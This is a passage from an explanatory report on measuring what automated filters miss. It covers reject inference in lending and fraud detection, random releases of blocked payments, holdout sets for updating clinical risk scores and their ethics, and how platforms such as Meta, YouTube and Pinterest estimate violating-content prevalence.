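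The scorecard was therefore useful, but it also rejected some reliable borrowers. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the two samples are otherwise comparable, 73% to 84% of the people it rejected would have defaulted, and the remaining 16% to 27% would have repaid.

Kozodoi and colleagues used the random sample to test several ways of training a scorecard without outcomes for rejected applicants:

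| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC on the random sample |
|---|---|
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 |
| Leave them out | 0.798 |
| Leave them out and reweight the accepted applicants | 0.804 |
| Guess labels for selected, clear cases | 0.817 |

Labeling all rejected applicants as bad, as some fraud teams do with blocked payments, was much worse than ignoring them. The best method gained only 0.018 over ignoring them, and the researchers conclude that reject inference has modest potential to improve a scorecard. The reweighting is also weaker than Stripe's. The researchers had to estimate the weights because Monedo's ordinary approvals had no known release probability. No weight can represent a kind of applicant that the lender never accepts.

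Guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid was more useful for measuring a scorecard's accuracy. An AUC calculated from accepted applicants alone was typically off by about 0.12. The researchers' method instead assigns each rejected applicant a random outcome based on their estimated risk, repeats this many times, and averages the results. Its typical error was 0.01. In simulations, it did better than ignoring rejected applicants even when the risk estimates were poor. But the researchers needed the 1,967 random approvals to show which methods worked on real borrowers.

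*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment in Nigeria with a lender that offers small loans through a phone app. Of 46,937 new applicants, half were eligible for automatic approval whatever their credit score, while the others had to meet the usual threshold. The lender limited its risk by capping first loans at randomly chosen amounts between about $2.75 and $35.75. It also kept its fraud checks in place, so the trial let through applicants with poor credit scores but not suspected fraudsters.

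The trial measured the effect on borrowers, not the accuracy of the score. Among 1,618 people surveyed about three months later, automatic approval raised subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly by reducing depression. The study found no large effect on income or spending. Across the survey sample, which included people approved in the usual way, 7% of loans ended in default and 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. Random approval can therefore benefit people a filter would have refused, a benefit that is missed if only the lender's losses are counted.

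### Guessing the labels instead

Some companies would rather infer the missing labels than release blocked payments to get them. In the eBay study from November 2026 described earlier, Qu and colleagues had 3.91 million blocked payments without outcomes. They used a language model to write a fraud filter's reward function, the code that scores the filter's decisions during training. For allowed payments, the reward depends on whether fraud occurred. For blocked ones, it depends mainly on the score from eBay's newest risk model, so the filter is rewarded for blocking when that score is high and for allowing when it is low.

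The researchers measured recall and precision in dollars instead of numbers of payments. At 80% recall on data from April to July 2026, the new filter had 55% precision, compared with 50% for a filter trained only on allowed payments and 47% for eBay's existing score. Across three levels of recall, the new filter's precision averaged 3.4 percentage points higher than that of the filter trained only on allowed payments, though results varied by month and sometimes favored the older method.

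These results cover only payments that eBay let through, so they cannot show whether the new filter is right about the blocked payments, which it was designed to learn from. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could pass on the old system's bias if that system blocked payments based on information the new risk model lacks, and they warn against treating the method's rewards as true labels. Randomly releasing one in 1,000 blocked payments would have given them about 3,900 real outcomes to check against.

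*Argo-Bench* (2026) shows how badly a model can fail when it treats a filter's past decisions as the truth. The benchmark tests AI agents on data from a simulated delivery company, where the researchers know which couriers steal orders. In the first half of the simulated year, the company's risk engine warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them, including 199 thieves. Of the 456 it left active, 254 were also thieves. The engine's deactivations therefore had 98% precision but caught only 44% of the thieves it had warned.

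One task asked agents to find the thieves among 308 couriers whom the engine had warned later in the year but never deactivated. GPT-6 Astra mainly used the engine's earlier decisions as labels and built a model that predicted them with an AUC of 0.93. GPT-6 Astra then acted on one courier and caught none of the 78 thieves. The engine had already missed these thieves, so a model that imitated it was likely to miss them too. The prompt had recommended these labels, which partly explains the failure. With a shorter prompt, GPT-6 Astra compared delivery records with the customers' buildings and caught 40 of the 78 without banning an innocent courier.

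### Who pays for the released fraud?

When a thief buys a television with a stolen card, the cardholder disputes the charge and the payment company takes the money back from the shop. If the company had released that payment as an experiment, the shop would bear the loss, while every business using the filter would benefit from what the company learned. The cardholder would also have to notice the charge and dispute it.

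At least one large payment company openly runs such a program. Adyen tells merchants on its *control traffic* page that it settles a very small, randomly chosen share of transactions regardless of their risk evaluation. Merchants can use the results to find rules that block good customers, and a later dispute on one of these payments confirms that the rule was right. Merchants do get something in return, but publishing a policy is different from asking each business for permission. A company could answer much of the objection by refunding merchants for released frauds, which would also give it a reason to release no more payments than it needs.

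Consent is less of a problem when a merchant runs the experiment itself. *3DS rule experimentation and optimization* (2023), from the food delivery company Deliveroo, describes tests in late 2022 of rules that send some customers through 3D Secure, an extra identity check by the card issuer. Deliveroo randomly exempted some users from one rule at a time and compared them with users who still faced it. It started with the rules that affected the most payments, because those gave results fastest.

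Smaller businesses may not be able to afford to let suspicious payments through. *are you auto blocking good customers*, by the fraud-software company Sift, gives the example of a surfboard shop that accepts 1,000 orders with scores above 90. The shop receives 950 chargebacks, which are disputed payments it has to return, and discovers 50 good customers. Sift calls this a false-positive rate of 5%, but it is the share of flagged orders that were honest, or one minus precision. Calculating the actual false-positive rate would also require the number of honest orders with lower scores. Sift accepts that some businesses will not want to take such losses, even briefly.

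Sardine, another fraud-prevention company, lists control groups as one of five imperfect ways to find wrongly blocked customers. The other four are testing rules on old data, reviewing declined payments by hand, surveying declined customers, and watching for blocked users who later return and behave well. These four cost less than letting fraud through, but none provides a random sample of outcomes. For example, customers who come back after a refusal may be unusually loyal.

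Even a company willing to absorb the losses from random releases will learn little from them about rare types of fraud. Suppose a filter blocks 20 attempts of one type each month. With a 5% release probability, there is a 36% chance that none of them goes through in a given month, and with 0.5% the chance is 90%. A model retrained on these data could lose the ability to detect that type, and the company would find out only when the new filter started letting it through. Setting a separate release rate for each type of fraud helps only with types the team can already recognize.

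Releases are also too slow for sudden attacks. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a working payment system that had 38 to 103 frauds a week in eight of nine weeks and 235 in the other. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) notes that chargebacks can arrive months after a payment. If a team released some of the payments in such a burst and waited 60 days for full results, the attackers may have moved on by then.

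## Should some patients go without a risk score so it can be updated?

A payment company risks money when it releases blocked payments. A hospital can do the equivalent by leaving some patients without a risk score, so that doctors treat them as they would have before the score existed. Liley and colleagues briefly suggested this as a remedy for naive retraining, in which a new score underestimates the risk of patients who were treated successfully. In *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025) develop the suggestion into a full procedure and work out how many patients it needs.

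### How the holdout works

Shortly before each update, the hospital chooses a group of patients at random and gives their doctors no score. These patients can still receive any treatment. The hospital fits the next score to this group alone and uses it for everyone else until the following update, when it draws a new group. Each new score therefore estimates a patient's risk under usual care, as the first one did.

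The paper's main example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. A score called ASPRE estimates a woman's risk early in pregnancy, and doctors can prescribe aspirin to women at high risk. In a deliberately exaggerated illustration, some women have a 60% risk under usual care, which falls to 2% if the score leads doctors to give nearly all of them aspirin. Naively retraining the score on these outcomes would lower it to about 2% for such women, and the false reassurance could then raise their risk to 70%, higher than with no score at all. In a holdout group, whose members get no score, similar women would still have a 60% risk, and a score retrained on their outcomes would reflect that.

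Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain why patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace a holdout group, even though using them would mean nobody had to go without a score. Patients in a holdout receive usual care, so doctors still treat some of them on their own judgement. A group of untreated patients includes only those whom doctors thought they could safely leave untreated, and the score affects which patients those are.

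Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but 300 of them look ill in a way the records don't capture. Without treatment, 60% of those 300 and 10% of the other 700 would come to harm, and treatment halves the risk. Doctors who have no score treat only the 300 who look ill. Of these, 90 come to harm, as do 70 of the others, for an overall rate of 16%. Now suppose doctors see a high score and treat 400 of the others as well. The 300 patients left untreated all look well, and 10% of them come to harm. A score fitted to those 300 would be 10% instead of 16%, more than a third too low.

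Recording the treatments does not fully solve this, because the records still lack anything the doctors saw but did not write down. A hospital can sometimes find a natural holdout, for example if some doctors choose not to use the score. This works only if their patients and their way of practicing are typical.

### How many patients to leave out

A small holdout produces an inaccurate score for everyone else, while a large one denies many people a useful score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total expected cost as:

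total cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here N is the number of people between updates and n is the number in the holdout. The average cost for a person without a score is k₁, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose doctor uses a score fitted to n people. Cost can mean only the number of harms, or it can include the expense of treatment.

The formula has a single best n under four assumptions. The care of people without a score must not depend on how many of them there are. More data must make the score more useful, and each additional person must improve it less than the one before. Finally, a score must be better than none if fitted to enough data, and worse than none if fitted to very little.

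Suppose N is 100,000 and we count only the harms that a perfect score would have prevented. Without a score, one person in 100 suffers such a harm. With a score fitted to n people, the rate is 2.5/n, so a score fitted to 250 people is no better than having no score.

| People in holdout | Avoidable harms in holdout | Avoidable harms among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 248 | 258 |
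| 2,500 | 25 | 98 | 123 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 48 | 98 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 23 | 123 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 10 | 210 |

The best holdout size is √(2.5 × 100,000 ÷ 0.01), or 5,000 patients. If the population were four times as large, the best holdout would only double, and its share of the population would fall from 5% to 2.5%. A national health service can therefore leave a smaller share of its patients without a score than a single hospital can.

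Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a larger holdout when the best size is uncertain. In the example, a holdout that is 4,000 people too small leads to 160 extra harms, compared with about 18 for one that is 4,000 too large.

### Why the total can grow more slowly than the population

A score also becomes less accurate as patients and medical care change, so the hospital has to decide how often to update it. Let N now be the number of people per year and u the number of updates per year. If constants are left out, the yearly cost has three parts:

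- people who go without a score: n × u
- errors because each score is fitted to only n people: N ÷ n
- errors because the score goes out of date between updates: N ÷ u

The three parts of the cost always multiply to N², so at least one of them must be N^(2/3) or more. The hospital can keep all three at N^(2/3) by setting both n and u to N^(1/3). With a million people a year, it would make 100 updates with 100 people in each holdout, and each part of the cost would be 10,000. If the population grows a thousandfold, the total cost grows a hundredfold.

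Real constants would change these figures, but a larger population would always require more frequent updates. If a hospital updates on a fixed schedule, the harm from an outdated score grows in proportion to N, whatever the size of the holdout. The best holdout size then grows with the square root of N. In a large population, the total harm comes close to that of an imaginary hospital that updates on the same schedule but can observe risk under usual care without withholding any scores.

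### Is there a better alternative?

Keeping the old score and naively retraining it both cause harm that grows in proportion to the population. An old score fits patients less well each year. Naive retraining harms patients immediately if the new score is inaccurate. If the new score is accurate, doctors use it to prevent the harms it predicts, which makes the next score inaccurate and harms patients in the following period.

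Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrated this by simulating a population of 200,000 in which the hospital intervened on the 10% of people with the highest predicted risk. The cost of never updating the model rose as the population changed, and the cost of naive retraining rose sharply. With a holdout, the cost stayed low except for a spike each time the hospital withheld scores.

They also argue that there is often no competitive alternative to a holdout. The mathematical part of this claim is weaker than it sounds. Their theorem covers any method that leaves some average error in the score no matter how much data it has, and a lasting error will naturally do more harm in a larger population. The claim therefore depends on a separate argument that every method without a holdout leaves such an error.

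To support withholding scores from some patients, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that scores and outcomes alone are not enough to work out the risk under usual care. But a hospital could use a causal correction if it also records treatments and has comparable treated and untreated patients. The researchers consider keeping such records impractical in most settings because it is hard to tell how much a score influenced a decision. Their reasoning is convincing for a family doctor managing several illnesses at once, but less so for their own example, where the intervention is a prescription for a single drug.

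The result also assumes that risk changes gradually and unpredictably over time. If risk never changes, the hospital should keep its original score and use it for every patient. A sudden change, such as a pandemic, can make a new score outdated at once, although the hospital could use another holdout to reset it. The comparison also favors holdouts only when the population is large enough. In the worked example, a clinic that put all 250 of its patients in the holdout would still not produce a score that was better than having none.

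Some of the same researchers used a different remedy when they updated a Scottish score for emergency hospital admissions. They gave each patient the higher of the old score and a refitted one, so that patients whom doctors had protected would not appear safe. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say this does not work in general. One drawback is that nobody's score can fall below its old value, even if the person's risk under usual care has fallen.

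### The pre-eclampsia plan

For ASPRE, the researchers imagined a population of 5 million in which the health service refits the score every five years. They took most of their inputs from published studies:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Pregnancies between updates | 400,000 (80,000 a year) |
| Women who receive aspirin | The 10% with the highest estimated risk |
| Untreated risk among the 10% chosen without ASPRE | 5.4% |
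| Untreated risk among the other 90% | 2.4% |
| Risk that remains with aspirin | 37% of untreated risk |

The two untreated risks come from a study of 8,775 women, 239 of whom developed pre-eclampsia. Together, the inputs give a rate of about 2.35% without ASPRE. The researchers did not have the original ASPRE data, so they used synthetic patients designed to resemble the real ones to estimate how the score improves with more data.

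One method, which assumes a particular shape for this improvement, estimated the best holdout size at 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), with 8,172 pre-eclampsia cases expected over five years. A more flexible method estimated 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. The exact size evidently matters little, since adding about 3,000 women changes the expected total by only eight cases. The published paper recommends a holdout of about 10,000 women, which is 2.5% of all pregnancies over the five years, or one in eight of that year's pregnancies if the health service recruits them all in the final year.

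The harm to women in the holdout is less clear. The 2023 preprint by Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues gives the rate without ASPRE as 2.35% in one place and 2.2% in another, while the plan implies a rate of about 2.04% for women with a score. On these figures, withholding the score from 10,271 women would cause between 17 and 32 more cases, while the whole plan would prevent roughly 630 to 1,230 cases compared with having no score. The preprint has no estimate of how many cases would occur if doctors kept using the old ASPRE score, which is the comparison an ethics committee would probably want to see first.

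### The ethical dispute

Ansari and colleagues object that withholding a model's risk score from randomly chosen patients amounts to a permanent or recurring randomized trial. Once doctors rely on the score as part of standard care, patients without it may be in danger or receive less than their fair share of treatment.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdout limits the error to the people in it, while every alternative spreads the error over the whole population. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on the holdout paper, develop this defense in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. They point out that a hospital must choose between keeping the old score, naively retraining it and using a holdout, and that each option violates some ethical principle.

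They also concede an important difference from an ordinary trial. Doctors can ethically assign patients to trial groups at random partly because of equipoise, meaning that the medical community does not know which group will do better. A holdout for updating a proven score lacks equipoise. If the score helps, patients without it are worse off, and if it doesn't, the hospital has no reason to use it. This strengthens the objection, since a trial can stop once the benefit is clear, but a hospital maintains a holdout because it believes the score helps.

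#### How serious is the harm?

The cost formula cannot settle the dispute because it adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. In the worked example, going without a score harmed one person in 100. If it harmed everyone who went without, and the accuracy of the score stayed the same, the formula would still give a holdout of 500 people, all of whom would be harmed. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score. They treat k₁ as infinite in these cases, and the hospital has to manage with a less accurate score.

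Chislett and colleagues compare two real models. SPARRA, the Scottish admissions score, estimates each person's risk of an emergency admission over the next year. Family doctors can see the scores, which are updated monthly, but also consider many other facts. Harm from withholding a score would probably be small and slow to appear, so the researchers think a holdout could be justified. The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates a hospital patient's risk every 15 minutes, and its alerts can prompt life-saving treatment. The researchers call a holdout for this model "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics", even with consent.

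An inaccurate sepsis score also does more harm than an inaccurate admissions score, so a holdout is often most needed where it is hardest to defend. Chislett and colleagues are still right to reject one for an alert that works, because patients without the alert would face immediate danger, while later patients would benefit only if the update succeeded.

#### How strong is the evidence for the score?

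That argument depends on the alert protecting patients, which is uncertain because the Epic model missed most sepsis cases in outside tests. When nobody knows whether a score helps (equipoise), withholding it at random is an ordinary trial. This uncertainty is common, since only a small fraction of publications on clinical risk models evaluate their effect on patients, according to *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*.

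A hospital may need many patients to detect whether predictions change outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) derives a formula for the number. To distinguish a harm rate of 10% from one of 5%, the formula gives about 213 people in each of two groups. For rates of 2.4% and 2.0%, it gives more than 10,000 in each. Even these numbers are low, because a study of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. The paper's test also assigns predictions at random, so it would falsely reassure doctors about some high-risk patients, which is harder to defend than giving those patients no score.

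The pre-eclampsia plan has the same difficulty. Chance alone could easily move the rate among 10,271 women by 0.3 percentage points in either direction, and the score's expected benefit is only 0.16 to 0.31 points. The holdout would be large enough to refit the score but might not show whether the score prevents any cases.

#### Can patients consent?

Chislett and colleagues consider three ways to choose a holdout. A simple random sample gives the most representative data, but only if the hospital doesn't ask for consent, since patients who agree are likely to differ from those who refuse. In the UK, doctors don't need a patient's consent to use a prediction model, and developers may not need it to train one on health records. Withholding a score is different because it may be against the patient's interests, and a patient who doesn't know about the holdout could reasonably expect the doctor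 to use every available tool.

Volunteers would know what they were giving up and could ask for their score at any time. But the new score could be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Consent also doesn't justify exposing someone to serious harm, and hospital patients who may have sepsis are in no condition to consent freely.

The third option is to withhold scores from whole hospitals or regions chosen at random. All the patients in one place then receive the same standard of care, and doctors don't have to ignore a score for one patient while using it for the next. This also protects the data, because doctors who see scores every day may learn what a high-risk patient looks like and apply that knowledge to patients without scores. But care then depends on where a patient lives, a few hospitals may not represent the whole country, and individual patients still have no choice.

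For a low-severity score such as SPARRA, randomly selecting regions seems easiest to defend, provided the health service announces it publicly. Chislett and colleagues warn that withholding scores without consent could damage trust, and call for more research into the views of patients and doctors.

### Designs that withhold less

A hospital could randomize only patients whose scores are close to the treatment threshold. Whether these patients should receive treatment is already uncertain, so withholding an alert harms them less on average than it would harm a patient at very high risk. The hospital could also avoid randomization by comparing patients just above the threshold with those just below it.

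*Designing a quasi-experiment* tests this second approach in a simulated heart-disease program. The program referred patients whose risk exceeded a threshold and adjusted that threshold after every 100 patients to keep referrals near 30%. At the final threshold, the method estimated that a referral raised the chance of attending a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true effect of 24.7.

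Both approaches can show whether an intervention helps patients near the threshold, but they can't replace a full holdout for retraining. Doctors would still receive alerts for all the patients at highest risk, so the hospital would have no recent record of what happens to those patients under usual care.

Another option is a stepped-wedge trial, which introduces a score at different hospitals at different times, in random order. Every hospital eventually receives the score, and those still waiting provide data on usual care. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales that used this design to study a score for emergency admissions in primary care. But the design supplies a holdout only for the first version of the score. When the health service later staggers an update, the hospitals still waiting will be using the old score, so their records will already reflect its influence.

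### Practice and regulation

Chislett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that holdout sets were "not yet standard". The Welsh trial measured the effect of introducing a score but did not keep a holdout group for later updates. The pre-eclampsia plan is a calculation based on published figures and synthetic patients. Neither shows how a health service would run a holdout year after year, or how patients would react to it.

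According to Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, the European Union treats each update of a risk model as a separate score that needs new approval, while the United States allows developers to update a model as necessary without requesting approval. Their source for the American approach is a 2019 proposed framework from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, so their description of it may not match current rules.

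They worry that the American approach could let the bias from naive retraining go unnoticed. Requiring new approval might not catch it either, because a naively retrained score can look accurate on recent records. The regulator would also have to ask whether doctors were acting on the previous score when the hospital collected the data.

British rules may make that question harder to answer. According to the 2023 preprint, a score that prescribes a specific intervention counts as a medical device in the UK, so developers offer many scores for information only. Doctors can then act on a score however they like, and the hospital may have no record of what they did in response.

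## How do online platforms count what their filters miss?

Unlike a bank that has blocked a payment, a social media company can still have reviewers judge whether a post it deleted was harmful. Reviewers can also read posts that the filter allowed. If the company pays for enough reviews, it can estimate how many harmless posts the filter deleted and how many harmful ones it missed, without putting any harmful post back online.

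Early removal still destroys some evidence. YouTube (2021) reported removing 75% of violating content before it had ten views. A video that nobody has watched attracts no complaints. Reviewers can still judge what it contains, but the company can't tell how many people it would have reached, so it has no outcome label for the video's reach.

### Why the proactive rate ignores misses

Platforms often publish the share of removed posts that their software found before any user reported them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls this the proactive rate. For hate speech on Facebook, it had passed 97% by 2021. The calculation includes only posts that Meta eventually found, so it does not measure recall, the share of all hate speech that the software catches.

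Suppose software removes 970 hateful posts, and moderators remove another 30 after users report them. The proactive rate is 97%. If 100 more hateful posts stay online unnoticed, the software's recall is 88%. If 9,000 do, its recall is under 10%, but the proactive rate is still 97%. If users report only 10 of the 30 posts, the proactive rate rises to 99%, even though the software catches no more posts than before.

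Meta concedes in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". YouTube's announcement was less careful in describing automated systems as detecting 94% of the violating content on YouTube, since that figure can only be a share of the violating content that YouTube found.

Platforms can't rely on user reports to count what their filters miss. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at the image-sharing site Pinterest (2026) point out that people rarely report harmful content they went looking for. At Pinterest, confirmed reports correlated only weakly with how much violating content users saw.

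### Random samples of views

The main alternative is to sample what people saw. Meta's *Prevalence* describes how the company samples views on Facebook and Instagram and has reviewers decide whether the content in each view broke a particular rule. The estimated prevalence is the number of violating views divided by the number of all views. A post that 1,000 people see therefore counts 1,000 times, and a post that the filter deletes before anyone sees it doesn't count.

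YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and estimates the share of views that went to videos that broke its rules, excluding spam. The two companies have published these figures, with Meta's coming from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026):

| Measure | Date | Share of views |
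|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | April–June 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | April–June 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |
| All violations except spam, YouTube | Launch of the metric, April 2021 | 0.16–0.18% |

The YouTube figure was more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. This figure doesn't show that YouTube was safer than Facebook, because the companies have different rules and YouTube combines violations of all its rules in one number. The rate can also change when the rules do. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight increase in early 2025 to stricter rules on online gambling.

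Both metrics have gaps. Meta's metric covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but leaves out private conversations. Reviewers also make mistakes, so Meta may have two people label the same sample and a third settle any disagreement.

### How many views do reviewers have to read?

At a prevalence of 0.05%, a random sample of 10,000 views contains 5 violations on average, with a standard deviation of about √5, or 2.2. If reviewers find exactly 5, the 95% range for the true prevalence runs from 0.016% to 0.117%, so the upper end is about seven times the lower. To get a margin of error of 10% of the estimate, they would need to find about 384 violations, which means reviewing about 770,000 views.

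Sometimes reviewers find nothing. If the prevalence is p, the chance that n random views contain no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if 10,000 views contain no violations, prevalence is probably below 0.03%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take 3 million views without a violation.

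Meta publishes limits of this kind for very rare violations, such as 0.04% for terrorist propaganda. It warns that small changes in a limit may mean nothing. A company that finds no violations in 10,000 views one quarter and none in 20,000 the next can halve its published limit even if the true rate has stayed the same. The rule also holds only if reviewers recognize every violation they read. If they recognize only half, the limit is 6/n.

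False alarms by reviewers matter even more. Suppose reviewers recognize 90% of violations but wrongly label one harmless view in 1,000 as violating. At a true prevalence of 0.05%, they would report about 0.145%, nearly three times too much, because there are so many harmless views to get wrong. Dobi and colleagues describe a correction for this, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true prevalence = (reported prevalence − reviewers' false-alarm rate) ÷ (reviewers' recall − reviewers' false-alarm rate)

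With the right inputs, this correction gives 0.05%. But if the company puts the false-alarm rate at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, it gives 0.028%. Pinterest usually publishes the uncorrected figure and tracks reviewers' errors separately, which seems sensible when such a small mistake can nearly halve the result.

#### Turning misses into recall

A low prevalence could mean that a filter catches nearly everything or that few people try to break the rules. To tell these apart, a platform can also review a sample of what it removed. Suppose users submit 10 million posts and the filter removes 18,000, of which 90%, or 16,200, broke the rules. Reviewers then read 10,000 of the remaining posts at random and find 5 violations, which suggests about 5,000 misses. Recall, the share of all violations that the filter caught, is 16,200 out of 21,200, or 76%. Because the estimate of misses is based on only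 5 violations, the 95% range for recall is wide, from 58% to 91%.

A fraud team could do this only by releasing blocked payments. The platform's result, though, gives every post equal weight. To work out what share of violating *views* the filter prevented, the platform would need to know how many people would have seen the deleted posts.

### Reading more of the suspicious posts

Reviewers find violations faster if the sample contains more views that are likely to be violating. If violations are more common in Facebook groups than in the main feed, for example, Meta samples more views from groups. Pinterest uses its safety classifiers' scores. Each day, the chance that it selects a piece of content is proportional to:

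views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The settings ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect which content is selected. The small number ε gives content with a score near zero some chance of selection. When calculating prevalence, Pinterest weights each selected item by one divided by its selection probability, as Stripe does with released payments. The classifier influences what reviewers read but not how they label it, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

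This method raised the share of violating content in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 for three types of violation, compared with sampling by views alone. But the estimate's precision improves by much less if the classifier gives many violations low scores.

Suppose 10 million views include 5,000 violations. The classifier gives high scores to 100,000 views, which contain 4,000 of the violations. The other 1,000 are scattered among 9.9 million views with low scores. A platform can afford 10,000 labels:

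| Labels for high scores | Labels for low scores | Violations found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 (random sample) | About 9,900 | 5 | 2,240 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 1,430 |
| 1,650 | 8,350 | 67 | 1,190 |

With an even split, reviewers find 40 times as many violations as with a random sample, but the error falls by only about a third. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the low scores. Each violation found there counts as 1,980 in the estimate, and there is a 60% chance that reviewers find none. If they find none, they would estimate a total of about 4,000, though by the 3/n rule there could be up to 5,900 more among the low scores.

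The most precise division of the labels, in the last row, puts five sixths of them on low-scoring views. It is as precise as a random sample of about 35,000, so reviewers have much less to read. But they still find only about one low-scoring violation in 8,350 labels, and developers need these examples most for retraining because the current classifier doesn't recognize them.

Pinterest's dashboards show how much precision is lost to uneven weights by reporting an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision. It equals the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If 99 labels have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4.

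#### Letting a language model do the reading

Pinterest can afford large samples because a language model labels them for about 95% less than human review costs. The system handles more than a million items a day. Its accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers' on test posts that policy experts had labeled, and people still check a random part of each day's sample. With 50,000 labels a day for one policy, Pinterest can typically detect a 6% week-to-week change in prevalence.

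The labeling model needs to be independent of the filter. If both misread the same coded insult, the filter will allow it and the labeler will count it as harmless, so measured prevalence will stay low. Pinterest keeps its labeler separate from the models that enforce its rules.

Meta's latest figures are harder to interpret. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes this to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta had announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, that its next reports would also use AI tools to measure prevalence. Some of the fall could therefore come from a change in labeling. Meta could check this by having people label a random part of the same sample.

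### What appeals reveal about false alarms

When a platform removes a post, the author can often ask for a second review, and a reversal usually means the removal was a false alarm. But the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If 30% of the people who wrote those 100 posts appeal and 5% of the others do, the platform receives 75 appeals and reverses 30 decisions. It could report that 40% of appeals succeed or that it reversed 3% of its removals, but 10% of the removals were mistakes.

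Some mistakes can't be appealed. According to the hateful conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta doesn't offer appeals where there are extreme safety concerns. It also restores some posts without an appeal, either because it notices the mistake itself or because circumstances have changed. The number of restored posts therefore doesn't equal the number of successful appeals or the number of mistakes.

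Reviewing a random sample of removals avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on who complains. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures for precision, which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This figure is much lower than one in ten because it is the share of all posts, not just removals, that were mistakes. People post hundreds of billions of items on the two services each quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

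### Meta's cutback as a natural experiment

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would reduce automated enforcement, giving outsiders a rare chance to see what happens when a large platform relaxes its filters. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 had been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. Meta kept searching for illegal and very harmful content but relied more on user reports for less serious violations. It also switched off systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several reviews before a removal.

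Meta reported that mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% by the second quarter.

These are counts of mistakes, so they would fall with fewer removals even if the filters were no more accurate. A platform that makes half as many removals with the same precision makes half as many mistakes. SMEX, a digital rights organization, similarly calls the improvement a byproduct of less proactive enforcement. Meta's later precision figures suggest that accuracy did improve somewhat, from between 80% and 90% in December 2024 to just over 90% on Facebook, if the company calculated both figures the same way.

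Meta described prevalence in the first quarter as largely unchanged for most types of violation. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose by more, and continued to move over the following year:

| Period | Violent and graphic content, Facebook | Meta's main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
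| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content; work to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Reviewer training and new review procedures |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months. The cutback clearly contributed, since Meta blames it for the increase in the second quarter of 2025. Its share of the increase is uncertain because Meta also changed how reviewers label the samples. Labeling changes alone can have large effects. On Instagram, measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to reviewer training and procedures. That was a larger relative change than the first-quarter rise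 in violent content.

Before the cutback, Meta had already traced an increase in measured violent content on Facebook to better training for the people who label samples, as reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). A platform can separate changes in content from changes in labeling by having reviewers relabel some old samples under the new instructions, as Pinterest does periodically.

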